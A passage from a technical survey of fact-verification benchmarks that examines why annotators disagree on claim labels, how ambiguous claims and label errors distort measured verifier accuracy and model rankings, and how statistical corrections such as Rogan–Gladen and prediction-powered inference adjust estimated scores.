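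Other disputes come from a vague word. *AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė et al., 2024) includes the claim "Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK." According to the passage, the coins have the same weight, size and metal as British ones and occasionally turn up in circulation across Britain. One annotator chose Supported, four chose Not Enough Information and two chose Refuted. "Can" might mean that a shopkeeper is likely to take the coins, or that the law allows their use. The passage supports the first reading but doesn't settle the second. Neither reading clearly leads to Refuted, so those two annotators may have inferred that the coins aren't meant to circulate in Britain.

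In a third example, the judges have to decide how far they may go beyond the passage. The claim is that having six wisdom teeth is rare. The passage says that most adults have four but some have fewer or more. Three annotators accepted the claim and two chose Not Enough Information. Having six is probably rare, but the passage would still be true if a fifth of adults had six.

Sometimes the source contradicts itself. The text of Tim Fischer's Wikipedia page listed him as Australia's ambassador to the Holy See from 2009 to 2012, while a table on the same page gave 2008 as his first year. A claim that he served from 2009 is precise and factual, but a verifier's verdict could depend on which part of the page its search returned. Both dates might be right if he was appointed in 2008 and took up the post in 2009.

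These disputes need different kinds of resolution. A definition of "can" would settle most of the dispute about the coins, and a rule about unstated inferences would settle the one about teeth. An official record could settle Fischer's dates. The judges could settle whether Boseman was a pioneer only if they first agreed that "pioneer" meant the first person to do some particular thing.

### Why two annotators differed in FActScore

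Min and colleagues sorted the cases in which two annotators had given different labels to the same claim.

| Reason for the dispute | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different interpretations of the facts | 21% | Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. |
| Subjective claim | 21% | Chadwick Boseman became an African American pioneer. |
| Annotation mistake | 21% | Jack Leach is a left-handed batsman. (The England cricket team's page lists this.) |
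| Likely but not stated | 16% | Leach has since become a member of the England Test team. |
| How strictly to judge | 11% | The building was the first LEED-certified building in Edmonton. (Wikipedia has it as the first with LEED Gold status.) |
| Wikipedia inconsistent | 5% | Tim Fischer was ambassador from 2009 to 2012. |
| Two people confused | 5% | Carlos J. Alfonso and Carlos Alfonso |

The paper doesn't give the number of cases. The smallest number that fits these percentages is 19, which would mean four mistakes, four subjective claims and one inconsistent page. With 19 cases, the 95% interval for the share of mistakes would be about 9% to 43%.

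Min and colleagues consider about 70% of the disputes inherently debatable, which matches the total for interpretation, subjectivity, inference and strictness. Their annotators disagreed on about 9% of claims, so roughly 6% of all claims led to a debatable dispute. They conclude that debatable claims are rare in biographies, but two annotators can agree on such a claim by chance. If people are evenly split on each debatable claim, two picked at random will differ only half the time. About 12% of claims would then be debatable, and more if opinion usually leans one way.

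The claim about Gerhard Fischer shows how hard it can be to say what the annotators disagreed about. His Wikipedia article is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)" and mentions his 1931 patent, but it also credits Alexander Graham Bell with inventing a metal detector in 1881. Min and colleagues explain that Fischer is widely known as the inventor of the metal detector, but that he actually commercialized it.

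An annotator who reads "inventor" as an occupation can accept the claim based on the title and the patent. Another may take it to mean that he invented the metal detector, and reject it because of Bell. Supported seems the better answer for the claim as written, since the claim doesn't mention a metal detector and a patent suggests that he invented something. However, the annotators read each claim below its original sentence, and if that sentence credited him with the metal detector, the stricter reading would be reasonable too.

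A similar dispute concerned whether Boseman "was a producer", because he had produced one music video. People can accept that fact and still disagree about whether one video is enough to make him a producer.

### Two other lists of reasons

Seo and colleagues divided their 159 ambiguous cases into four main categories, with four cases left over:

- Contextual, 60 cases (37.7%). The document is incomplete or refers to something indirectly. In one example, the claim names the photographer Terry Richardson and the document mentions only "Richardson".
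- Linguistic, 47 cases (29.6%). A word or sentence has more than one reasonable reading. A betting company said that its tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the claim is that it apologized.
- Knowledge, 32 cases (20.1%). The judge needs a fact that isn't in the document, such as that the phonetic symbol ɲ stands for the Spanish ñ.
- Numerical, 16 cases (10.1%). The verdict depends on rounding.

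In the contextual cases, the claim is complete but the document is missing information, unlike cases where the claim has lost a name or a condition. The example for the numerical category is weak. The claim is that the average American man weighs "around 198 pounds", and the document gives 197.9, which "around" surely covers.

The list has no category for subjective claims, partly because Seo and colleagues' filter had already removed opinions. It therefore can't show whether opinions cause more disputes than unclear wording.

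Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had three people judge 50 claims against Google search results. All three agreed on 41. Song and colleagues traced the other nine disputes to four sources, without giving a count for each:

- An annotator made a mistake, such as accepting a claim about Luis Guillermo Rivera because of a page about Guillermo Sucre.
- The claim or the evidence was open to interpretation. One claim listed traits that parents "can" choose in a baby, but the search results described what they "could" choose in theory. Another was about Jessica Barboza, a name that several people share.
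- The claim was long and complex. An example is that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship "solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world".
- The evidence supported the claim only indirectly. The claim was that the disposal of radioactive waste aims to ensure public health, and the source listed "protection of the general population" as an objective.

The three annotators gave three different verdicts on the claims about Barboza and Norris. Splitting the Norris claim wouldn't help much, because a judge could confirm the victory and the reputation separately and still not know whether the victory had solidified the reputation.

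Indirect evidence appears in all three studies, although the researchers used different sources and instructions. Contradictory sources seem much rarer. Of the 320 claims in Song and colleagues' full study, the annotators found only seven (2.2%) where some search results supported a part of the claim and others contradicted that same part.

### Claims that are broader than the evidence

Many benchmark claims come from rewriting a sentence in the source, so their wording tends to fit the evidence. To get claims written without the evidence in view, Glockner and colleagues had crowdworkers turn yes/no questions that people had typed into a search engine into 10,722 statements. Annotators then compared each statement with passages of up to 20 sentences from a relevant Wikipedia page.

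Two annotators judged whether each passage supported or refuted a claim. If either decided that it did, at least three more judged it. Annotators could also flag a verdict as uncertain, or mark a passage as relevant even though it didn't settle the claim. Of the resulting 51,369 claim-passage pairs, 33,155 had at least five verdicts, and about a fifth of those received both a Supported and a Refuted verdict.

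Carelessness explains little of this disagreement. The annotators had to pass a quiz and a review of their first 100 tasks, and they departed from the guidelines in only 3.2% of the tasks checked later. They also disagreed more when at least one of them had flagged a doubt. Glockner and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows any number of annotators. Among pairs with at least five verdicts, alpha was 0.55 when nobody had flagged a doubt and 0.21 when somebody had.

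Annotators who reached different verdicts often relied on different sentences. In pairs where at least two annotators shared a verdict, agreement on the choice of evidence sentences (alpha) was 0.26 among all annotators and 0.57 among those with the same verdict. Some disagreements that appear to be about meaning may therefore be about which sentence matters most.

To find out what made claims hard, one author with training in linguistics coded most of a set of 384 items by the type of inference they required. A second coding of 20 items gave a kappa of 0.67. The largest drops in agreement were linked to vague words, likely but unstated inferences, and *underspecification*, in which the claim is more general than the evidence. Implied meanings, background assumptions and unclear references had smaller effects. Together with control variables such as length and negation, the six types explained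 37% of the variation in agreement.

The claim "You cannot have a skunk as a pet" is underspecified because it doesn't name a country. According to the passage, keeping skunks is legal in Britain. Five annotators chose Refuted, one chose Supported and one chose Not Enough Information. Those who chose Refuted may have treated Britain as a counterexample to a general rule, while the annotator who chose Not Enough Information may have wanted to know which country the claim was about. The original question didn't name a country either, so the omission didn't come from splitting a longer text into claims.

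A claim may seem clear until it is paired with a particular passage. For example, annotators compared the claim "It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation" with a passage about secret recording. Some chose Refuted, because open recording is legal, and others chose Not Enough Information. A filter that checks only the claim, like the one Seo and colleagues used, would have trouble detecting this kind of ambiguity.

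### Does subjectivity cause most of the disagreement?

FActScore reports how many disputes involved subjective claims but not how many subjective claims passed without dispute, so its figures can't show whether subjective claims are disputed more often than factual ones.

*Peerify* allows a rough comparison of objective and subjective claims. OpenAI's o4-mini tagged 444 of the paper's 800 peer-review claims as objective and 356 as subjective. The two models that labeled the claims disagreed on 41.4% of the objective ones and 38.2% of the subjective ones, and a human broke the ties. This 3.2-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% interval about −4 to +10), but the interval makes it unlikely that subjective claims caused many more disputes than objective ones.

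This test measures disagreement between two models, which labeled claims from the authors' replies. Whether authors accepted a criticism of their paper's novelty is usually a question of fact, even though novelty itself is a matter of opinion. The instructions may therefore have removed much of the subjectivity. When two people labeled 300 of the claims, they agreed almost perfectly (kappa about 0.96), and the final labels matched theirs about equally often for objective (90.5%) and subjective (90.1%) claims.

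The annotators split on the claims about coins, teeth and skunks, though none of them is a matter of taste. Removing opinions from a benchmark would not remove these disputes.

### Dropping the claim

The simplest treatment is not to score such claims. Song and colleagues tell the model that extracts claims to ignore opinions, advice, hypotheticals and personal stories. They compared their lists of claims with those from SAFE, which is designed to extract everything and produced items such as "I am 1000% better." Three people judged which list had more verifiable and less unverifiable content, and they preferred the new lists in 334 of 360 comparisons. This is good evidence that the filter works as intended, but not that the resulting scores are more accurate.

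Dropping claims works well for plain value judgments, which a verifier cannot check, but is less useful for interpretive claims that look factual. The claim about Chuck Norris, for example, passed Song and colleagues' filter and still produced three different verdicts.

Removing opinions can also change a benchmark in unexpected ways. *Peerify* has 175 claims with high-confidence labels and a slice of 131 claims without opinions, apparently drawn from the 175. Accuracy was lower on the smaller slice in 14 of the 20 combinations of five judging models and four retrieval methods. The opinions were apparently easier to judge than the other claims. The mix of labels also changed, because 18 of the 44 missing claims were Not Supported and only four were Supported.

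### Adding a label for claims nobody can settle

A separate label, such as "unevaluable", lets annotators keep a claim without having to give a verdict. It is especially useful when sources contradict each other, because the annotator can record the conflict instead of picking a side.

Such labels tend to cover several different problems. Song and colleagues' "inconclusive" label includes claims with an unclear referent, claims with conflicting evidence and claims for which the search found too little. It applied to 135 of their 320 claims, and for 128 of these, evidence on some part of the claim was missing. They investigated 15 inconclusive claims further. Two were too vague to check, reading the full web page settled one, and evidence from another search weakly contradicted one. They could not settle the remaining 11.

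Song and colleagues later merged "inconclusive" with "contradicted" because few claims were contradicted. Offering a judging model the third label can still change its answers. When the team asked models for three labels and merged two afterwards, GPT-4o's overall F1 rose from 0.813 to 0.841, but the scores of three other models fell by 0.010 to 0.017.

Annotators have to notice that a claim is ambiguous before they can label it as ambiguous. Glockner and colleagues found that vague and underspecified claims had below-average agreement even when no annotator had flagged a doubt. They infer that annotators often don't notice the other reading. For example, someone who takes "can" to mean "is legally allowed to" has no reason to flag the claim as ambiguous.

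### Tightening the instructions

Clearer instructions could resolve many disputes about inference and strictness. For example, they could require judges to accept any claim that a reasonable reader would consider highly likely, and to treat numbers as matching if they round to the same figure. The verifier's prompt would need the same rules.

Seo and colleagues' results suggest that a model's labels can depend on how strictly the prompt defines support. In their basic prompt, they told o1 that a document need only strongly imply the claim, and it labeled 136 of the 159 ambiguous claims Supported. In a prompt with nine worked examples, they told it to reject a claim if any information was missing from the document, and it labeled 96 Supported. The number fell in all four main categories, though only from 16 to 15 for the numerical cases. Because the examples changed along with the rule, the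 rule may not have caused the whole drop.

A rule can make annotators agree without making their verdict more informative. If a guideline defines "can" as "is legally allowed to", every annotator may choose Not Enough Information for the claim about Gibraltar coins. But a traveler may only want to know whether shops would take the coins. Rules also work only for disputes that their writers anticipated, and vague words are too varied for a guideline to list them all.

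### Keeping the spread of verdicts

Glockner and colleagues treat every annotator's verdict as a valid view of the claim. Instead of merging the verdicts into one label, they ask the model to predict what share of annotators chose each. One of their measures compares the predicted shares *q* with the human shares *p*:

score = 1 − ½ × (sum over the three verdicts of |p − q|)

For the claim about Gibraltar coins, 1/7 of the human labels are Supported, 4/7 are Not Enough Information and 2/7 are Refuted. A model that assigns 100% probability to Not Enough Information is correct under ordinary accuracy because it matches the majority label, but its overlap with the human distribution is only 0.57. A model that assigns 20% to Supported, 50% to Not Enough Information and 30% to Refuted has an overlap of 0.93.

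They tested four methods on DeBERTaV3-large, a small language model from 2021. The baseline learns one label per pair. *Temperature scaling* adjusts the trained baseline's probabilities, typically making them less extreme. The *multi-label* method decides separately whether each verdict applies, so it can choose several. *Distillation* trains the model on the share of annotators who chose each verdict. The table gives the results when the model read the whole passage. F1 measures how well it identified every verdict that at least 20% of annotators had chosen.

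| Method | Match with the human shares | F1 on verdicts chosen by at least 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | 0.765 | 0.782 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.783 | 0.801 |
| Multi-label | 0.795 | 0.884 |
| Distillation | 0.826 | 0.867 |

All three methods beat the single label. Distillation was best at matching the shares, and the multi-label method was best at finding all the common verdicts, as each was trained to do. Temperature scaling helped least, but it needs no retraining.

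The strongest argument for keeping the spread of individual verdicts is how much a single label discards. Even the merged label would match only 66.9% of the individual verdicts for pairs that an annotator had flagged as doubtful, compared with 93.4% for the other pairs. Keeping the spread suits vague and underspecified claims, where each reading is defensible and no rule is obviously right.

Training the distillation model on pairs flagged as ambiguous raised its score on those pairs but slightly lowered its score on clear ones. When trained only on unflagged pairs, the model scored 0.928 on unflagged pairs and 0.642 on flagged ones. Adding flagged pairs to the training changed these scores to 0.905 and 0.751. The model's estimate of the share of annotators who chose Refuted was off by an average of 0.19 when at least one annotator had chosen it, compared with 0.04 when none had.

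Five verdicts are also only a rough estimate of how people in general would split. Suppose that half of all careful judges would choose Supported for a claim and half Refuted. Samples of five would differ from the true share by an average of 19 percentage points, so a model that predicted 50% every time would score only about 0.81 despite being exactly right. More annotators would reduce this noise, but most benchmarks can barely afford two.

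Annotators can disagree because of mistakes as well as different readings. The two Refuted verdicts on the Gibraltar coins count toward the target whether those annotators had a defensible reading or overlooked part of the passage. Asking annotators to review their own reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, would help remove the mistakes first.

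## What the causes do to measured accuracy

A wrong verdict from the verifier can match a wrong human label and count as correct, so each cause does not simply subtract from measured accuracy.

### When both sides make mistakes

Take a two-way scheme in which every claim has a right answer. Let *h* be the share of human labels that are wrong and *m* the share of the verifier's verdicts that are wrong. The two sides match when both are right. They also match when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. If their mistakes are independent, measured accuracy is

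A = (1 − h)(1 − m) + hm

In Seo and colleagues' collection, at least 6.7% of the labels were wrong. At that rate, a verifier that is right on 90% of claims has a measured accuracy of 0.933 × 0.90 + 0.067 × 0.10, or 84.6%. A perfect verifier would score 93.3%, the highest score possible for a verifier whose mistakes are independent of the label errors.

Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences in accuracy between verifiers. If h is the share of labels that are wrong, each point of true accuracy adds only 1 − 2h points to measured accuracy. Here that is 0.87 points, so a true lead of 5 points appears as 4.3.

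The assumption of independence is the weak part. If *s* is the share of claims on which both sides are wrong, then for any amount of overlap

A = 1 − h − m + 2s

If the verifier and the annotators made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on 0.67% of claims in this example. The overlap could be as low as zero, or as high as 6.7% if the verifier repeated every one of the annotators' mistakes. The verifier would still be right 90% of the time, but its measured accuracy could be anywhere from 83.3% to 96.7%. It would score higher than a perfect verifier if more than half of its mistakes were also the annotators' mistakes.

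Annotators and the verifier can make overlapping mistakes without copying, because some claims are hard for everyone. Suppose half the claims are easy, with error rates of 1% for annotators and 2% for the verifier, and half are hard, with rates of 12.4% and 18%. The overall rates are still 6.7% and 10%, and the mistakes are independent within each half, but measured accuracy rises from 84.6% to 85.6%.

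Seeing the verifier's answer can make annotators agree with it more often. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a model to judge whether the items that chatbots recommend exist in a catalog. Human annotators saw the model's verdict on the labeling form, and the paper acknowledges that this biases their labels toward the verdict.

The 143 hidden claims in *DeepFact* allow a rough check of whether the experts and the agent made mistakes independently. If they did, both would have been wrong on about 15 claims, and both were wrong on 16. The agent was right on 104 claims (73%) but matched the experts' first labels on only 80 (56%), so the experts' mistakes lowered its measured accuracy by 17 percentage points. Their mistakes may overlap more on claims without planted errors.

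Ambiguous claims further lower the highest accuracy a verifier can be expected to reach. In Seo and colleagues' collection, a verifier that was right on every unambiguous claim and matched the labels on half of the 159 ambiguous ones by chance would score 88.8%.

### A worked audit

Suppose a verifier disagrees with the human label on 150 of 1,000 claims, so its measured accuracy is 85%. An auditor rereads the 150 and finds 25 wrong labels, 35 claims that nobody can settle, and 90 errors by the verifier.

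| Step | Verdicts counted as right | Claims counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 850 | 1,000 | 85.0% |
| Correct the 25 wrong labels | 875 | 1,000 | 87.5% |
| Drop the 35 unsettled claims | 875 | 965 | 90.7% |
| Subtract 34 shared mistakes | 841 | 965 | 87.2% |

The second and third steps can only raise the figure, because the auditor has looked only at claims that already counted against the verifier. The last step requires knowing how often the verifier and the annotator made the same mistake, which this audit can't show. If both were wrong on 4% of the 850 claims where they agreed, that makes 34 shared mistakes, so the true accuracy is 87.2% and more than half of the apparent gain from the audit disappears.

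The matching verdicts will also include some unsettled claims on which the two sides happened to agree. If there are another 35 of these, dropping them too lowers the third figure only from 90.7% to 90.3%, so they matter much less than shared mistakes.

Rereading a small random sample of the matching verdicts gives only a rough estimate of the number of shared mistakes. If the auditor rereads 100 and finds four shared mistakes, the 95% interval for the share of such mistakes runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. That means between 13 and 84 mistakes among the 850 matching verdicts, and a true accuracy between 82.0% and 89.3%. The measured 85% lies inside that range, so this audit could not show whether it was too low or too high.

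### When cleaning changes the ranking

Correcting labels matters most when it changes which verifier scores highest. Seo and colleagues scored nine models before and after correcting wrong labels and removing ambiguous claims. The table gives macro F1 from 0 to 100, with ranks in brackets. "R1" marks versions trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original collection | Cleaned collection | Ambiguous claims alone |
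|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 (7) | 79.5 (7) | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 (8) | 78.1 (8) | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

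MiniCheck, the small model trained for verification, fell from second place to fifth, going from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind. On roughly 1,590 cleaned claims, a score in the low eighties has a 95% margin of error of about 2 points, so o1's new lead is probably real, but R1-Llama's half-point lead over MiniCheck could easily be chance.

The last column looks odd, since Llama 3.1 8B scores higher than the much stronger o1. Seo and colleagues suggest that the scores are low because the original benchmarks treated unclear cases differently. But inconsistent labels alone can't explain them, because a coin toss would match about half of the labels and o1 matched only about 16 of the 159, judging by the published figures.

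Most of this is explained by how the cases were selected. Each was included because at least one of four frontier models had contradicted its human label. A model that reasons like those four will contradict the same labels and get a very low score. This is consistent with the low score of o1, which comes from the same company as two of the four. A weak model such as Llama 3.1 8B makes more mistakes of its own, and some of them happen to match the label. The last column is therefore a poor measure of which model handles ambiguity best.

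Strictness also affects these scores, because most of the ambiguous claims were originally labeled Not Supported. MiniCheck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the two highest scores, accepted only about 56% of the ambiguous claims, while o1 accepted 86%. Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the cleaned claims but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. The published shares imply that o1 accepted the claim and Sonnet rejected it in all but one of their 49 disagreements on ambiguous claims. So models scored higher on the original collection for being strict on claims where strictness was not clearly right.

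The selection of claims for rereading may also exaggerate MiniCheck's fall. Nobody reread claims where MiniCheck was right and both the human label and the four frontier models were wrong, and close relatives of some of those four models remained in the ranking. MiniCheck's rank also depends on the mix of datasets. It still ranked second of the nine, ahead of o1, on the cleaned claims from eleven of the fourteen datasets, but last on the multi-step claims in CoverBench.

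### Is five points a safe margin?

Usmanova and colleagues advise researchers to treat accuracy gaps below about 5 points as possible label noise. They also suggest that a new system should beat a simple word-based classifier by more than this margin before anyone relies on the improvement.

This number doesn't follow from the evidence they give. Their main support is that both of their model coders classified 38% of sampled errors as annotation mistakes or debatable. Because that is a share of errors, it would come to 11% of all claims for a system with 70% accuracy and 21% for one with 45%. The kappa of 0.55 between the two coders measures how consistently they sorted the errors, so it doesn't give the share of wrong labels either.

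The overlap formula shows what label noise can do to a gap. For two verifiers tested on the same claims,

A₁ − A₂ = (m₂ − m₁) + 2(s₁ − s₂)

The first term is the true gap. The second depends on how many of the annotators' mistakes each verifier shares. If both verifiers' mistakes are independent of the annotators', wrong labels shrink the expected gap but cannot reverse it. Two equally accurate verifiers score 5 points apart only if one shares the annotators' mistakes on an additional 2.5% of claims. With 6.7% of labels wrong, that is an additional 37% of the annotators' mistakes.

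Seo and colleagues' results suggest that shifts of this size occur between very different models. Cleaning moved the gap between MiniCheck and o1 by 4.9 points. Among the seven larger general-purpose models, no gap moved by more than 2.7 points. These shifts are in macro F1 and include the effect of dropping ambiguous claims, so they are only a rough guide to how wrong labels affect accuracy.

Chance can matter more than label noise on a small test set. Usmanova and colleagues' published accuracies are consistent with test sets of about 500 claims for AVeriTeC, 300 for SciFact and 154 for ClimateFEVER. An accuracy of 45% on 154 claims has a 95% margin of about 8 points. When two systems are compared, the margin for the gap between their accuracies depends on how often only one of them is right. If that happens on a fifth of the claims, the margin is about 5 points with 300 claims and 2 points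 with 2,000.

Five points is therefore a sensible rule of thumb for comparing dissimilar systems on several hundred uncleaned claims. It is too strict for two similar models tested on thousands of claims, and too lenient for a test set the size of ClimateFEVER's.

### From single verdicts to a model's score

Many users of a verifier care less about each verdict than about the overall result, such as the share of a chatbot's claims that Wikipedia supports. One verifier can judge individual claims better than another but estimate this share less accurately. Min and colleagues found this with two of their verifiers. One judged claims with ChatGPT. The other used the small LLaMA model and accepted a claim only if the word-by-word method also supported it. The F1 scores in the table are for unsupported claims.

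| Biographies written by | Human score | ChatGPT verifier: score | ChatGPT verifier: F1 | LLaMA verifier: score | LLaMA verifier: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 47.6% | 87.5 | 41.1% | 83.2 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 65.1% | 80.2 | 58.7% | 70.5 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 72.3% | 65.8 | 61.6% | 53.3 |

On InstructGPT's biographies, the ChatGPT verifier had the better F1 but overestimated accuracy by 5.1 points, while the LLaMA verifier underestimated it by only 1.4 points. By a rough calculation from these figures, both verifiers wrongly accepted about nine of every 100 claims. The ChatGPT verifier wrongly rejected about four, while the LLaMA verifier wrongly rejected about ten, so the LLaMA verifier's mistakes nearly cancelled out. Making fewer wrong rejections gave the ChatGPT verifier its whole advantage on single claims, but it also made the total less accurate because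 fewer of the wrong acceptances were offset.

This cancellation isn't dependable. On PerplexityAI's biographies, the LLaMA verifier's score was 9.9 points too low. Min and colleagues recommend running both verifiers on any new system and reporting how well the two sets of scores correlate. Across the 13 sources they scored (twelve models and human writers), the correlation was 0.99. This suggests that the two verifiers rank the systems in a similar order, but they could correlate almost perfectly even if one always gave higher scores.

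*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* shows the same kind of cancellation. Its judge made 24 errors against the human labels, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other, so the estimated rate was off by only 4 points.

Godbole and Jia show that verifiers with similar accuracy can misestimate error rates in opposite directions. On a set of summaries of media interviews, their five verifiers all had balanced accuracies between 68% and 72%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects.) Yet three of the verifiers underestimated every summarizer's error rate, and the other two overestimated it. GPT-4 Turbo's estimate for one summarizer was 12.9 points too low.

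The problem grows when researchers score whole responses and count a response as supported only if every claim in it is. GPT-4 Turbo's worst underestimate on the same summaries rose to 29.8 points under this rule, because missing a single unsupported claim can pass the whole summary. Strict verifiers instead reject too many fully supported responses. If a verifier accepts 95% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it will pass only 60% of fully supported responses with ten claims each.

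Biased totals can still rank systems correctly if the bias is the same for every system. Godbole and Jia checked whether judges and human labels agreed on which pairs of systems differed significantly. On eight datasets with at least six systems each, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human labels on an average of 26% of pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck on 20%, either missing a significant difference or reporting one that the labels did not show. When the human labels put one system significantly ahead, no judge put the other significantly ahead. On one set of news summaries, though, GPT-4 Turbo's estimate was off by 7.3 points for small models and 0.8 for large ones, which would distort a comparison between the two groups.

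### Correcting the total

If a verifier's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove the bias. *Sensitivity* is the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts, and *specificity* is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. If *p* is the true share of supported claims, the verifier's observed score will on average be

observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts the correct acceptances and the second the wrong ones. Solving for *p* gives

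p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a verifier with a specificity of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.95 accepts 70% of a chatbot's claims. The corrected share is 0.50/0.75, or 66.7%.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that judge other models' answers and show that the direction of the bias depends on the true score. The verifier in this example overestimates any system whose true score is below 80% and underestimates any system above that. A second chatbot with a true score of 90% would be measured at 87.5%, so a real gap of 23 points between the two chatbots would appear as 17.5.

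The error rates have to be estimated from a *calibration set*, a sample of claims with both human labels and verifier verdicts, and this adds uncertainty. Suppose the verifier has judged 10,000 of the first chatbot's claims, and annotators have labeled another 300 chosen at random. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the estimated share of supported claims.

| Estimate | Centred on | Margin |
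|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score | 70.0% | ±0.9 points |
| The 300 human labels alone | 66.7% | ±5.3 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 66.7% | ±4.6 |
| Raw score minus the average error in the sample | 66.7% | ±3.7 |

The raw score has by far the narrowest margin of error, but the true value falls outside it. Rogan and Gladen's correction is only slightly more precise than using the 300 labels without the verifier. Lee and colleagues found that it can even be less precise. They tested seven judging models on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, and for all seven, human labels alone would have been more precise. On an easier benchmark, the correction was already more precise than human labels alone with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

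The last row is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. It takes the verifier's score on the large set and subtracts the amount by which the verifier overestimated the score on the hand-labeled sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large random samples, this estimate's variance is always smaller than that of Rogan and Gladen's correction. A refined version gives the verifier less weight when its verdicts are less informative. In this example, it would reduce the margin to about 3.5 points.

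#### When the calibration set doesn't match

Prediction-powered inference, the more precise method, depends on the hand-labeled sample having the same mix of claims as the large set. Suppose researchers use the 300 labels from the first chatbot, where the verifier's score is 3.3 points too high, to correct the second chatbot's score. Prediction-powered inference would lower that score from 87.5% to 84.2%, further from the true 90%, while Rogan and Gladen's correction would return 90%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan and Gladen's correction because benchmarks often reuse old calibration sets on new systems.

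That advantage depends on the verifier having the same sensitivity and specificity on both chatbots' claims, which is doubtful. In Min and colleagues' data, the ChatGPT verifier's specificity appears to have been about 84% on InstructGPT's biographies and only 74% on ChatGPT's. Using the InstructGPT rates to correct the other two scores moves both further from the human scores. ChatGPT's score goes from 65.1% to 66.3%, compared with a human score of 58.3%, and PerplexityAI's goes from 72.3% to 76.1%, compared with 71.5%. These calculations are rough because the published F1 values and scores don't cover exactly the same claims, but the errors are large enough to rule out routinely using error rates measured on one chatbot to correct another's score.

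Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with exam questions instead of retrieved evidence. Mistral Large judged answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

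The correction made matters worse because its formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and a small denominator magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. The denominator is zero for a judge whose verdicts carry no information, and it was only 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The refined version of prediction-powered inference, also calibrated separately, got the direction right but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead.

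Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and this denominator for each model, with confidence intervals, but these checks can still miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and their denominators were not clearly different, yet correcting their scores with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

Researchers don't always have the labels to run such checks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects for the errors of a classifier that decides whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The paper estimates a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 from 164 labeled pairs, then applies these rates to 65,704 pairs. None of the labeled pairs compared two human reviewers, so the paper calls it plausible but untested that the same error rates hold for such pairs.

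Corrected rates can be unreliable when they rest on few labels, even if the classifier's error rates do carry over. The specificity of 0.968 comes from 94 dissimilar pairs, three of which the classifier wrongly matched, and the 95% interval for this error rate runs from about 1% to 9%. If the classifier called 5% of a group of pairs similar, the formula would return 2.2%, but wrong matches could account for all 5%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity for one of its catalogs from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

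#### What the correction treats as true

Both methods treat the human labels in the calibration set as correct, so errors in those labels carry over into the corrected score. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators don't disagree or that a fixed procedure has settled their disagreements.

In the example with 300 labels, suppose 6.7% of the labels are wrong at random. The estimated sensitivity falls from 0.95 to about 0.92 and the specificity from 0.80 to 0.71. The corrected share falls from 66.7% to 64.4%, which is the share these annotators would have labeled Supported if they had checked every claim. If all the mistakes were supported claims labeled Not Supported, the most common direction in Seo and colleagues' audit, the corrected share would be 60.0%, further from the true 66.7% than the uncorrected 70%. The labels in a calibration set therefore need checking before anyone uses them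 to correct a score.
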